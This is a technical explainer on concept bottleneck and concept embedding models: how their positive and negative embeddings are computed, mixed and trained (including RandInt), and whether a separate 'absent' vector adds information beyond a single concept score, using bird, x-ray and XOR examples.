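# How concept embedding models represent the absence of a concept with its own vector

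## Concept bottlenecks and what a score of zero says

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that first predicts a set of human-named properties of its input, called concepts, and then predicts a label from those concept predictions. A later variant, the concept embedding model (CEM), gives each concept two vectors, one for its presence and one for its absence, where an ordinary CBM has a single number. Researchers build both so that a person can see which concepts a prediction rests on and correct the wrong ones. How useful the second vector is depends on how much information the single number carries about an absent concept, and it carries fairly little.

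### Structure and training

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its present form, reviving an older idea from face recognition and animal identification. One of the paper's two tasks was to name a bird's species from a photograph. The dataset, CUB, has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with yes/no attributes such as "has white wings". *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) describes a version in which "wing color" becomes one concept for red wings, another for brown wings and so on. Each concept is labelled 1 if present and 0 if absent.

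The attribute labels, which came from crowdworkers with no expertise in birds, were noisy. Koh and colleagues cleaned them by majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crows were labeled as having black wings, every crow got that label. They then kept only the attributes shared by at least ten species, which left 112 of the original 312.

The concept encoder turns a photograph into 112 scores. A sigmoid function squeezes each score into the range from 0 to 1, and the result is the predicted probability that the bird has the attribute. The label predictor receives the concept scores and nothing else from the photograph. In the bird model it is one linear layer. For each species it multiplies every score by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant called the bias:

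total for a species = b + w₁ĉ₁ + w₂ĉ₂ + … + w₁₁₂ĉ₁₁₂

The species with the highest total is the prediction.

Concept bottleneck models (CBMs) differ in which number they pass to the label predictor, and this changes what a zero means. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes a Boolean CBM, which rounds each probability to 0 or 1, from a Fuzzy CBM, which passes on the probability itself. Some of Koh and colleagues' bird models pass on the logit, the unbounded number that the sigmoid turns into a probability.

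Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts. Independent training fits the encoder to the concept labels and the label predictor to the true concept values, and joins them only afterwards. Sequential training fits the encoder first and then trains the label predictor on the encoder's own, imperfect predictions. Joint training fits everything at once, minimising the label loss plus λ times the concept loss. As λ shrinks towards zero the model turns into an ordinary network with no commitment to the concepts, and as it grows the result approaches sequential training. On the birds they found these error rates:

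| Training | Species error | Concept error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint (λ = 0.01) | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network, no concept training | 17.5% | – |

Joint training closes most of the gap to the standard network because the label loss can reshape the scores. The concept errors are very low, but a model that always answered "absent" would be wrong only about a tenth of the time, because absent labels outnumber present ones by about nine to one on average. Koh and colleagues weighted the concept loss to keep the encoder from drifting toward that answer. The F1 score, which averaged 0.92, is a fairer check because it doesn't count correct absences.

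### Correcting a single score

At test time, a person can overrule the encoder by changing a concept's score, which is called an intervention. Suppose the model gives "has white wings" a probability of 0.8, but a birder can see that the wings are grey. She sets the score to 0 and the label predictor recomputes its totals, which may change the predicted species. The intervention is easy to follow because it changes only one of the 112 scores. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues give the example of a black bird with a black beak. Changing its size from medium to large while holding everything else fixed may change the prediction from crow to raven.

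A concept's label of 0 or 1 can't be used directly as a logit, so Koh and colleagues set the logit to the 5th percentile of its values over the training data if the concept was absent, and to the 95th if it was present. They suspected that this workaround made corrections less effective, so they trained another joint model whose label predictor takes probabilities. It responded better to corrections, but without them its species error was 22.4%, compared with 19.9% for the first model.

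They also corrected related attributes together. When a birder names the wing colour, that one answer sets the matching wing-colour concept to 1 and the other wing-colour concepts to 0.

Accuracy on the birds improved substantially, but only after several groups of attributes had been corrected. On the second task, grading arthritis from knee x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error (root mean square, on a scale from 0 to 3) from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Independently trained models gained the most, which makes sense because their label predictors had learned from true concept values. A correction can also work as a hint. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, describes a radiologist who tells the model about bone spurs before it has processed the x-ray.

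### What a zero can stand for

Suppose a label predictor receives plain 0s and 1s, and its total for "crow" uses an invented bias of 1, a weight of 3 on black wings and a weight of −4 on white wings. A black-winged bird gets 1 + 3 × 1 − 4 × 0 = 4, and a white-winged bird gets 1 + 3 × 0 − 4 × 1 = −3. Although white wings count heavily against "crow", their absence adds nothing to the black-winged bird's total, because any weight multiplied by 0 is 0.

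The absence still has an effect, and that effect sits in the bias. Write c for the white-wings score. Since −4c equals −4 + 4(1 − c), the total for "crow" is also

−3 + 3 × (black wings) + 4 × (no white wings).

This gives 4 and −3 for the two birds, as before, but now the missing white adds four points. A linear predictor can therefore still use absence as evidence under the 0/1 coding. However, a list of contributions, each a weight times a score, shows none for any absent concept. The bias is one number per species, and it combines the effects of lacking white, red, yellow and everything else with how common the species is in the training data. It is also the same for every photograph, so it cannot represent how a particular bird lacks white wings. If the nine-to-one average held for a typical photograph, about a hundred of the 112 terms in the sum would be zero.

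*What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) describes the same arrangement for neural networks in general. They define a neuron as encoding the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation. They show that a network can build such a neuron from a negative connection to whatever detects the concept, plus a source of positive activation. That source can be another concept, an average over the previous layer, or the bias, which has the advantage of not depending on the input. One of their examples is a classifier that separates Irish setters from Sussex spaniels partly by the lack of spaniel features. By this definition, the total for "crow" already encodes the absence of white wings, but the concept layer represents that absence only as a zero.

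Using logits as concept scores is not clearly better. A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of one half, so zero represents complete uncertainty. A confidently absent concept gets a negative score, which contributes to the total, but only as presence with the sign reversed. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that negative scores caused problems in a model that matches images to texts by multiplying their concept scores. Two negative scores multiply to a positive one, so an image and a text could appear to match over a concept that neither has. They also note that it is often unclear whether a negative score means that a concept is negated or merely missing. They therefore set every negative score to zero. This removes the false matches, but, as Hesse and colleagues point out for the same operation in another setting, it also makes an actively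 suppressed response look identical to no response.

The labels have a further problem, which is that people preparing datasets use 0 to mean different things. When a birder sees a grey wing and denies that it is white, the 0 records an observation. When the wing is out of view, the 0 may not. In the bird experiments, Koh and colleagues set the corrected value of any concept not visible in the photograph to 0, whatever the species' label. They did so reasonably, because a person cannot correct what she cannot see. But in their training labels, the majority vote gives every crow black wings, even a crow whose wings are behind a branch, so a hidden black wing is labelled 1 in training and set to 0 in an intervention.

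The x-ray data have a similar gap. Radiologists assessed most of the clinical features only in patients who had ever reached a certain grade of arthritis in at least one knee. For everyone else, Koh and colleagues followed earlier work and filled in zeros, assuming that unassessed patients did not have the features. As a result, the concepts could no longer separate most x-rays of the lowest grade from those of the next, and the researchers had to merge the two grades.

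Automatic labelling adds another kind of zero. Shi and colleagues use an object detector, and a concept gets a 1 if the detector finds it with enough confidence and a 0 otherwise. They query the detector only about the concepts listed for the image's own class. A zero can therefore mean that the detector found nothing, that it found the concept with confidence below the threshold, or that they didn't query it about that concept.

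The label predictor receives the same 0 in all of these cases. Because the concept labels are only 0 or 1, nothing specifically trains the encoder to output a probability near 0.5 for "cannot tell" when a wing is hidden. If anything, the majority vote trains it to predict the wing from the rest of the bird. Some later models have a separate value for "unknown", which a plain CBM lacks.

### Concept sets that leave something out

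The concepts also limit what the model can predict. A concept set is incomplete if it does not determine the label. Espinosa Zarlenga writes the condition for completeness as I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0, where I is mutual information. This means that once the concepts C are known, the input X adds almost no information about the label Y. A model that must recognise reptiles without a concept for scales has an incomplete concept set. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives another example, a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. The right treatment may depend on whether the cancer has spread, which concepts such as tumour grade cannot show.

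Sometimes there are too few concepts to tell all the classes apart. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues built a face-recognition task with six yes/no concepts and 256 classes. Six such concepts have 64 possible combinations, so a predictor that receives only their true values can output at most 64 of the classes.

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) measures the loss with a toy task. The label is 1 when at least two of three independent yes/no concepts are present. A network given the true values of only two concepts reaches an AUC (the chance that a random positive case outranks a random negative one) of 0.875. That is about the best it could do, because the two known concepts disagree half the time, and the label then depends entirely on the third.

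Espinosa Zarlenga argues that concept sets are usually incomplete. Concept labels are expensive, and it is hard to list every concept that a future task will need. Data cleaning makes the sets even less complete because it removes rare features first. Koh and colleagues dropped eight of their eighteen x-ray features because at least 95% of the training images lacked them, which left too few positive examples to learn from.

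One early response was to accept lower accuracy. When the bottleneck holds true 0/1 values, every prediction follows from concepts that a person can name and check. But accuracy falls further as more concepts are missing. Espinosa Zarlenga trained CBMs on the birds with varying numbers of concepts, and found that accuracy fell most in the models that best keep other information about the species (called leakage) out of their scores, such as independently trained ones. A hospital with an incomplete list of concepts would knowingly be choosing a less accurate model than an ordinary network.

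The other response was to widen the bottleneck. A Hybrid CBM adds unlabeled units beside the concept scores, and the label predictor uses both. The extra units are meant to pick up whatever the named concepts miss. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) credits Sawada and Nakamura with another early version, from 2022. Because the missing concepts have no labels, the extra units can learn only from the label loss, so the encoder can't be trained on its own first.

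Mahinpei and colleagues tried this on their toy task, with two labelled units and one free unit that could have learned the third concept. The free unit did not learn it reliably. Across repeated runs, it predicted the third concept with an AUC of 0.4 ± 0.4, and it sometimes also carried information about the two labelled concepts. The spread may overstate the failure a little, because an AUC near 0 means that the unit tracks the concept with its sign flipped, and training does not fix the sign of an unlabelled unit. Still, a person looking at the unit could not know what it stood for, or whether a high value meant that the concept was present or absent.

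Interventions also become less effective in the hybrid design. If a birder corrects "has white wings" to 0 while an unlabelled unit still encodes white wings, the label predictor receives both the correction and the mistake. Koh and colleagues had already seen this problem in a similar design, which has a side channel running directly from the input to the label. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) treats models with such additional inputs as a distinct family. Researchers are still working on the problem, and *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) proposes an extra channel whose contents change along with the concepts that a person corrects.

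Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues judged neither response good enough. They objected that the Hybrid CBM's extra capacity belongs to no particular concept. The CEM attaches its extra capacity to the named concepts, with one vector for "present" and another for "absent". The researchers intended the pair to let the model build evidence both for and against a concept, so that absence would be more than a multiplication by zero. But a vector has a lot of capacity, and training on the label loss can encode in it anything that helps to tell species apart, whether or not it relates to missing white wings. It is therefore unclear whether giving absence its own vector makes the model represent absence or only adds capacity.

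## How the two embeddings are computed, mixed and trained

A CEM starts as an ordinary image classifier. For the birds, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues took ResNet-34, a standard image network already trained on other photographs, and changed its last layer to output a list of numbers h, the latent code, instead of class scores. The entries of h have no labels or agreed meaning. The rest of the model depends on the photograph only through h.

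### Two vectors from one code

For "has white wings", two small layers each turn h into an embedding, which is a short list of numbers (a vector). One layer outputs the positive embedding c⁺, for presence, and the other the negative embedding c⁻, for absence:

c⁺ = a(W⁺h + b⁺)

c⁻ = a(W⁻h + b⁻)

Each layer has its own weight matrix W and biases b. The function a is a leaky ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones towards zero. Every concept has its own two layers, so 112 concepts need 224 layers. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used one layer per embedding instead of a deeper network because the number of parameters grows with every concept.

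The model computes both vectors for every photograph, so a gull with white wings still gets a negative embedding for them, and a crow still gets a positive one. The weights and biases are the same for every photograph, but the latent codes differ, so a crow's negative embedding differs from a cardinal's. In principle, c⁻ can therefore represent how a particular bird lacks white wings, which the fixed bias of an ordinary CBM cannot do. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) describes a later variant that gives each concept a fixed pair of vectors, the same for all photographs, and adds to each an adjustment that depends on the photograph.

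### One probability from both vectors

The concept probability p comes from the two embeddings together:

p = σ(u·c⁺ + v·c⁻ + b)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, u and v are lists of weights, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. All 112 concepts share the same u, v and b. With 16 numbers in each embedding, the scoring function has only 33 parameters. Sharing them saves space, but the embeddings have to encode presence in the same combination of entries for white wings as for a hooked beak.

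The score depends on both vectors, so the concept labels do not constrain either one alone. If training set every weight in v to zero, p would depend only on c⁺, and the model could probably still fit the concept labels about as well, because c⁺ and c⁻ come from the same latent code. The labels that mark white wings as absent would then have no effect on the negative embedding. This is an extreme case, but the design allows it.

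A newer model does rule it out. Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models*, kept the one-layer generators but scored the two embeddings separately. For a concept without finer sub-concepts, c⁺ gives a probability p⁺ that the concept is present, c⁻ gives a probability p⁻ that it is absent, and the model averages the two estimates:

p = ½(p⁺ + 1 − p⁻)

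If p⁺ is 0.2 and p⁻ is 0.9, p is 0.15. p can get close to 0 only if the negative embedding indicates absence by itself. The two estimates can also contradict each other. If both are 0.9, p is 0.5, the same as if both were 0.5.

Some software called CEM differs from the 2022 design. In PyTorch Concepts' *Source code for torch_concepts.nn.modules.low.predictors.mix*, part of a library for building concept-based models, the mixing step takes a single embedding for each yes/no concept and splits it into two with a layer shared by all such concepts. According to PyTorch Concepts' *Source code for torch_concepts.nn.modules.high.models.cem*, the concept's score is computed from the single embedding, before the split. The loss on the concept labels therefore doesn't train the layer that makes the pair, and both vectors are computed from the same few numbers. Results for the negative embeddings of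 the 2022 design may not carry over to this version.

### Mixing the vectors and predicting the label

The model next combines the two vectors in proportion to the concept probability:

ĉ = p·c⁺ + (1 − p)·c⁻

An example with invented numbers and only two entries per embedding shows the whole calculation. Suppose that for "has white wings" the generators output c⁺ = (2, 0.5) and c⁻ = (−0.2, 1). Let the scoring weights be u = (0.5, 0.4) and v = (2, −3), with b = 0. The positive embedding adds 0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.2 to the score, and the negative one adds 2 × (−0.2) − 3 × 1 = −3.4. The sum is −2.2, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of 0.1. The mixture is then

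0.1 × (2, 0.5) + 0.9 × (−0.2, 1) = (0.02, 0.95).

If the label predictor's weights on these two entries are (1, −1) for some species, the concept contributes 0.02 − 0.95 = −0.93 to that species' total. This contribution is sizeable even though the concept's predicted probability of being present is only 0.1. In an ordinary CBM with the same probability and a weight of 1, the concept would contribute 0.1, or 0 if a birder set it to absent.

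When a birder does intervene, she changes p and leaves both vectors as they are. If she can see that the wings are white after all, she sets p to 1, so that c⁺ replaces the mixture outright. The contribution moves along a straight line between the two extremes, because the label predictor is linear:

| Concept probability | Mixture | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (set to absent) | (−0.2, 1) | −1.2 |
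| 0.1 (as predicted) | (0.02, 0.95) | −0.93 |
| 0.5 | (0.9, 0.75) | 0.15 |
| 1 (set to present) | (2, 0.5) | 1.5 |

A birder who agrees with the model still changes the total slightly, because confirming that the wings are not white removes the last tenth of c⁺ from the mixture and lowers the contribution from −0.93 to −1.2.

*Learning to Receive Help* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues, 2023) describes an ordinary CBM as a CEM in which c⁺ is always the number 1 and c⁻ is always the number 0, so the mixture equals p.

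The model repeats the calculation for every concept and joins the mixtures end to end to form the bottleneck. The label predictor is again one linear layer, with a weight for each combination of bottleneck entry and species. The model's explanation for a person is still the list of 112 probabilities, but the label predictor receives the mixtures instead. In each mixture, p only sets the proportions of two vectors that also change with the photograph. Two birds with identical concept probabilities can therefore get different species totals, which could not happen in an ordinary CBM that passes on its probabilities.

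### The two losses

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained all these parts at once, by minimising

task loss + α × concept loss.

This is the joint training of Koh and colleagues, with α in place of λ. Both losses are cross-entropies, so each penalty is minus the logarithm of the model's probability for the right answer. If p is 0.1 for white wings, the concept penalty is −log 0.9, or about 0.11, when they are absent and −log 0.1, or about 2.3, when they are present. The researchers set α to 5 for the birds and to 1 for their other tasks. On the birds and faces, they also weighted the concept loss to offset label imbalance, as Koh and colleagues had.

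An α of 5 multiplies the whole concept loss, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues define in their 2023 paper as an average over the concepts. With 112 concepts, an error on any single one therefore has a weight of 5/112, or about 0.045, before the correction for imbalance, while the species error has a weight of 1.

### What each vector learns from the label

Training adjusts the model by gradients, the rates at which the loss changes as each number in the model rises. Let g be the gradient of the task loss with respect to the mixture, with one entry for each entry of ĉ. Differentiating the mixture formula gives the gradients for its three ingredients:

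- for c⁺: p·g
- for c⁻: (1 − p)·g
- for p: g·(c⁺ − c⁻)

Each training step moves the numbers slightly against their gradients. In the example, suppose the bird belongs to the species with weights (1, −1), so the loss falls as that species' total rises. Ignoring the other species and the overall scale, g is (−1, 1). The positive embedding gets a push of 0.1 × (1, −1) and the negative embedding a push of 0.9 × (1, −1). The push on c⁻ is nine times as large because c⁻ makes up nine tenths of the mixture and the positive embedding only one tenth.

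The derivative of the task loss with respect to p is the dot product of g and c⁺ − c⁻, which is (2.2, −0.5), and it comes to −2.7. The task loss therefore pushes p up, whether or not the bird has white wings, because c⁺ supports the right species better than c⁻ does. If the wings are grey, the concept loss pushes p down, and α determines how far p can drift from the true label. An ordinary CBM under joint training has the same conflict, but a CEM can also lower the task loss by changing c⁻ without changing p.

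The shares p and 1 − p describe only the direct route from the task loss to the embeddings. The loss also affects them indirectly, because p is itself computed from c⁺ and c⁻. This indirect route adds g·(c⁺ − c⁻) × p(1 − p) × u to the gradient for c⁺, and the same expression with v in place of u to the gradient for c⁻. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.09 in the example and at most 0.25, and it shrinks as the model becomes more confident, which reduces the indirect contribution.

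The concept loss reaches the embeddings only through p. Write t for the true concept label, 0 or 1. Leaving out the weighting, the gradient of this loss is proportional to (p − t)u for c⁺ and to (p − t)v for c⁻. At any training step, the concept labels therefore push the negative embedding only along v, which is the same for all 112 concepts. Since the embedding has 16 dimensions, the concept labels supervise only a small part of it. In the other 15 independent directions, only the task loss acts on the embedding, which takes whatever form helps the label predictor tell species apart.

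### RandInt

The gradients also show that the positive embedding c⁺ gets the least training on the examples where a correction would depend on it. Suppose that the bird has white wings but the model gives them a probability of 0.1. A birder's correction would replace the mixture with c⁺ alone. But during training on this photograph, c⁺ gets only a tenth of the direct task gradient, and the label predictor trains on a mixture that is nine tenths c⁻.

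Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues dealt with this by intervening at random during training, a procedure they named RandInt. For each concept separately, the mixture is

- t·c⁺ + (1 − t)·c⁻ with probability 0.25
- p·c⁺ + (1 − p)·c⁻ with probability 0.75

On average, the true label replaces the predicted probability for 28 of the 112 concepts in each photograph. After training, the model uses its own probabilities unless a person intervenes.

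The gradients for a replaced concept follow from putting t where p stood. The label t is a fixed 0 or 1, so one embedding gets the whole of g and the other gets nothing. The probability p no longer appears in the mixture, which means that the task loss has no effect on it. This also closes the indirect route. For the example, the direct task gradients are:

| Gradient for | Ordinary step, p = 0.1 | RandInt step, concept present | RandInt step, concept absent |
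|---|---|---|---|
| c⁺ | 0.1·g | g | 0 |
| c⁻ | 0.9·g | 0 | g |
| p | g·(c⁺ − c⁻) | 0 | 0 |

The concept loss still compares p with t on every step, so it updates both embeddings, including the one that the task loss no longer updates.

If p stayed at 0.1 while the concept was present, the positive embedding's average share of g would more than triple, from 0.1 to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.325. If the concept was absent, the negative embedding's share would rise only from 0.9 to 0.925. RandInt therefore makes a large difference where the model is wrong and little difference where it is already right and confident. But most concept labels in the bird data are 0, so the negative embeddings receive most of the task gradient with or without RandInt.

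Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues liken RandInt to dropout, which switches off random units during training so that a network does not rely too heavily on any of them. They describe RandInt as training an average over a very large set of CEMs that differ in which concepts get feedback from the species label. They chose the probability of 0.25 by testing different values on the bird data. Higher values slightly reduced species accuracy, and the improvement in the model's response to corrections levelled off at about 0.25.

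RandInt has a different effect in an ordinary CBM. Replacing p with t there gives the label predictor a constant for that concept, so the task loss cannot train the encoder through it. As the replacement probability approaches 1, the result approaches independent training. In a CEM, the label predictor still receives the embedding that matches t, so that embedding keeps learning from the task loss. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argue that this is why RandInt suits CEMs, and that in a CBM with an incomplete concept set it may only discourage the label predictor from relying on the concepts.

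RandInt still only roughly simulates how a birder would correct the model. The 2023 paper points out that it penalises a wrong species prediction equally whether the model has received one correction or fifty, so training does not specifically encourage the model to improve as it receives more corrections. RandInt also treats all concepts as equally likely to need correcting. On the bird dataset, it draws each concept separately, although people correct related concepts together. The 2023 model replaces RandInt with simulated sequences of corrections, which on the bird dataset cover whole groups of related concepts at a time.

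### Size and cost

Each embedding has 16 numbers for the bird and face datasets. For the birds, the bottleneck therefore has 112 × 16 = 1,792 units, compared with 112 in an ordinary CBM. The label predictor for the 200 species grows from 22,400 weights to 358,400.

The 2023 paper counts 25.7 million parameters in the CEM and 21.4 million in a jointly trained CBM, a difference of about 4.3 million. The wider label predictor explains only 336,000 of these, so the generators must account for most of the rest. Their size depends on the length of the latent code h, which the published descriptions give differently. The 2022 paper gives h the same length as an embedding, which would be 16, while the 2023 paper gives it one entry per concept, which would be 112. Neither length would add anything like 4.3 million parameters, but a length of about 1,000 would, and 1,000 is the usual output length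 of ResNet-34. The length of h limits how much detail about the bird the negative embeddings could contain. If h had 16 entries, all 224 embeddings would be functions of those 16 numbers, while 1,000 entries could carry far more detail.

The extra time is modest because nearly all the computation happens in the image network, which both kinds of model need. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that a pass through the training data took less than 10% longer on the birds and faces. Their 2023 timings on the birds are similar. A pass took 40.8 seconds for the CEM, which is 8% and 11% longer than the 37.8 and 36.8 seconds for two jointly trained CBMs. The CEM also stopped improving after fewer passes, 174 on average compared with 226 and 211. Repeated runs varied by 22 to 35 passes, so this is weak evidence that the CEM learns faster, but there is no sign that the second vector makes training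 longer overall. RandInt adds almost no time because it only overwrites some probabilities at random.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also varied the length of the embeddings on the face task and on a version of the bird task with a quarter of the concepts. Accuracy improved until the embeddings had about 8 to 16 numbers, then changed little. The response to corrections followed a similar pattern. On this bird task, a CEM with 2 numbers per embedding was less accurate than an ordinary network of equal capacity, but by less than 1.5 percentage points.

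Longer embeddings most likely helped because the additional numbers carried information that the named concepts left out, as both tasks had incomplete concept sets. A linear label predictor can represent the full effect of a yes/no concept's value with a single number and the predictor's bias, so longer embeddings would not have helped if they held only that value.

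## What a second embedding adds to a single score

A second embedding or a longer one may add nothing to a single score, and simple algebra shows when. The derivations below start from the formulas of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues but do not come from their paper.

### Rewriting the mixture

Collecting the terms that contain p turns the mixture formula into

ĉ = c⁻ + p(c⁺ − c⁻).

In the earlier example, c⁻ was (−0.2, 1), the difference c⁺ − c⁻ was (2.2, −0.5), and the label predictor's weights for one species were (1, −1). "Has white wings" therefore contributes

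−1.2 + 2.7p

to that species' total. With p = 0.1 this gives −0.93, as before.

Now suppose that the two vectors were the same for every photograph. Then −1.2 and 2.7 would be constants. One could add −1.2 to the species' bias, use 2.7 as the weight on p, and have an ordinary CBM that passes on its probabilities. The same works for all the concepts at once. If wᵢ stands for the species' weights on the i-th mixture, then

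total = (b + Σ wᵢ·cᵢ⁻) + Σ [wᵢ·(cᵢ⁺ − cᵢ⁻)] pᵢ.

The round brackets hold the new biases, one per species, and the square brackets hold the new weights, one per concept and species. The CEM's label predictor would then do no more with its 358,400 weights than an ordinary CBM does with 22,400. With fixed vectors, a more complicated label predictor would not help either, because the mixtures would still depend only on the 112 probabilities. A CBM with an equally complicated predictor could match it.

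With fixed vectors, the one visible difference would be that a list of contributions would show −1.2 for an absent concept instead of 0. But that number is arbitrary, because adding (1.2, 0) to both vectors and lowering this species' bias by 1.2 would change the contributions for "absent" and "present" from −1.2 and 1.5 to 0 and 2.7 without changing the total. The other species' biases would need similar adjustments. Only the difference between the two contributions, 2.7, has a definite size, and a single weight can already express it.

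This comparison assumes that p comes directly from the latent code, as in an ordinary CBM. The 2022 design computes p from c⁺ and c⁻, so p would be the same for every input if the vectors were fixed.

### A probability can carry more than the concept

Even when a prediction depends on p alone, p can carry information about the label beyond whether the concept is present. Parisini and colleagues trained CBMs on a toy task with two concepts, where the label was 1 if at least one of them was present. When the concept loss had a weight of 0.01, the scores for the first concept were distributed more like the label than like the concept.

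In one of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' synthetic tasks, each input is computed from three hidden random numbers, and the three concepts are whether each number is positive. The label is whether the first two numbers add up to more than zero. The signs of those two numbers determine the label only when they match. A Boolean CBM, which rounds its probabilities, reached 77.8% accuracy, while a Fuzzy CBM, which doesn't, reached 98.4%. An unrounded probability can presumably indicate how far a number is from zero as well as its sign. The CEM also reached 98.4%, so the second vector did not measurably improve accuracy on this task.

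### What changes when the vectors vary

Since fixed vectors add nothing to p, any gain in information has to come from vectors that vary with the input. The −1.2 and 2.7 then become different numbers for each photograph x:

total = b + Σ wᵢ·cᵢ⁻(x) + Σ pᵢ(x) [wᵢ·(cᵢ⁺(x) − cᵢ⁻(x))].

The first sum contains no concept probabilities. If a birder set all 112 concepts to absent, the second sum would vanish but the first would remain. Because each negative embedding is a layer applied to h, the remaining sum is an ordinary neural network classifier with one hidden layer of 1,792 units. In principle, it could still identify the species of a bird that the birder says has none of the listed attributes.

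*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) discusses the general case of a label predictor whose parameters depend on the input. Such a predictor can express more when the concepts are incomplete, but nobody knows its parameters before the input arrives, so nobody can check in advance how it will behave on new data. The paper describes a compromise in which the model selects its parameters from a fixed, finite set, so that a person can inspect every option beforehand.

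They also define a function as interpretable to a user if the user reaches the same results from the same inputs. With fixed vectors, a birder could work out every species' total from the 112 probabilities and a table of weights. If the vectors vary, the probabilities alone are not enough for her to do this.

### The XOR test

The exclusive-or (XOR) task, another synthetic task, shows what varying vectors make possible. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues drew 3,000 random points from the unit square and kept a fifth of them for testing. The first concept is present if the horizontal coordinate exceeds 0.5, and the second if the vertical one does. The label is 1 if exactly one concept is present. All the models below used a linear label predictor.

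| Model | Accuracy on XOR |
|---|---|
| Boolean CBM | 51.33% |
| Fuzzy CBM | 51.42% |
| Hybrid CBM | 99.23% |
| CEM | 99.17% |
| Standard network, no concept training | 99.33% |

The two concepts fully determine the label, but the ordinary CBMs failed because a linear predictor adds up a separate contribution from each concept.

To see why this matters, suppose that each embedding in a CEM depended only on its own concept. Call the first concept's contribution A₀ when it is absent and A₁ when it is present, and the second concept's B₀ and B₁. The model predicts 1 when the total is above zero, so a correct model needs

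- b + A₀ + B₀ < 0 (neither present)
- b + A₁ + B₁ < 0 (both present)
- b + A₁ + B₀ > 0 (only the first present)
- b + A₀ + B₁ > 0 (only the second present)

Adding the first two lines gives 2b + A₀ + A₁ + B₀ + B₁ < 0, while adding the last two shows that the same sum is greater than zero. These can't both be true, so at least one of the four cases comes out wrong, however long the embeddings are.

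The argument still works if an embedding records its own coordinate exactly, and not just whether it exceeds 0.5. The total is again one contribution from each coordinate, and accuracy on evenly spread points cannot exceed 75%. The CEM reached 99.17%, so at least one concept's embeddings must have carried information about the other concept.

The ordinary CBMs stayed well below 75% because they were trained to minimize cross-entropy. When all four cases are equally common and the predictor receives the true concept values, cross-entropy is lowest with both weights at zero, and the model then gives every point a probability of one half.

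Here is one way a CEM could solve the task, using a single entry from each of the first concept's embeddings:

| First concept | Second concept | c₁⁺ | c₁⁻ | Passed on | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| absent | present | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| present | absent | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| present | present | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The first concept's negative embedding is 1 when the second concept is present and −1 when it isn't. It contains no information about the first concept, whose probability can come from other entries. The label predictor needs only the first concept's mixture of this number and can ignore the second concept's mixture. Correcting the first concept flips the label, as it should, but correcting the second has no effect. We can't tell from the published accuracy whether the trained CEM learned this solution or another.

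A Fuzzy CBM could also have solved XOR in principle. Suppose its two scores were (0.1, 0.1) when neither concept is present, (0.95, 0.45) or (0.45, 0.95) when only one is, and (0.55, 0.55) when both are. Every score is on the correct side of 0.5. The sums are 0.2, 1.4, 1.4 and 1.1, so a threshold of 1.2 separates the labels. But the concept loss penalises such scores. A present concept with a score of 0.55 adds about 0.60 to the loss, compared with 0.05 for a score of 0.95. A CEM can store the extra information in the vectors without changing the probabilities. The second embedding thus removes a conflict between the concept loss and the task loss. This is an advantage, but it has little to do with representing absence.

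On the XOR task, the Hybrid CBM did just as well as the concept embedding model, using extra unlabelled units instead of a pair of vectors. The result therefore shows that extra capacity helps, not that a separate vector for "absent" does. A more flexible label predictor could also have solved the task from the two concept values alone.

XOR is an extreme case of a common problem. When Parisini and colleagues added non-linear terms to three synthetic tasks, the accuracy of linear predictors given the true concepts fell from 100% to 69%, 81% and 86%. CBMs trained on such tasks tend to encode the missing relationships in their concept scores. Barbiero and colleagues accept some extra information about the label if it is well controlled, but consider information about other concepts always undesirable. By that standard, a CEM with a linear predictor can solve XOR only in an undesirable way.

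### How much one embedding can hold

The image models have room for far more than one other concept. According to Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, the latent code h has 16 numbers for the birds, as does each embedding. The matrix W⁻ that produces a negative embedding is then square. If it is invertible, as nearly all square matrices are, one can run the calculation backwards:

h = (W⁻)⁻¹(a⁻¹(c⁻) − b⁻)

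Here a⁻¹ is the inverse of the leaky ReLU. The inverse exists because the leaky ReLU shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them all to zero, as an ordinary ReLU does.

The negative embedding for white wings could therefore contain all the information available to the rest of the model, enough to calculate the other 223 embeddings, all the probabilities and the species totals. When p is close to 0, as it is for most attributes of a typical bird, the label predictor receives the negative embedding almost unchanged.

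The design permits this, but it may not happen. An invertible matrix can still shrink some directions so much that the information in them is useless in practice, and the label predictor can only combine the entries linearly. If h has about 1,000 numbers instead, as the parameter counts published in 2023 suggest, a 16-number embedding cannot hold all of h this way. But the 112 negative embeddings together have 1,792 numbers, which would be enough.

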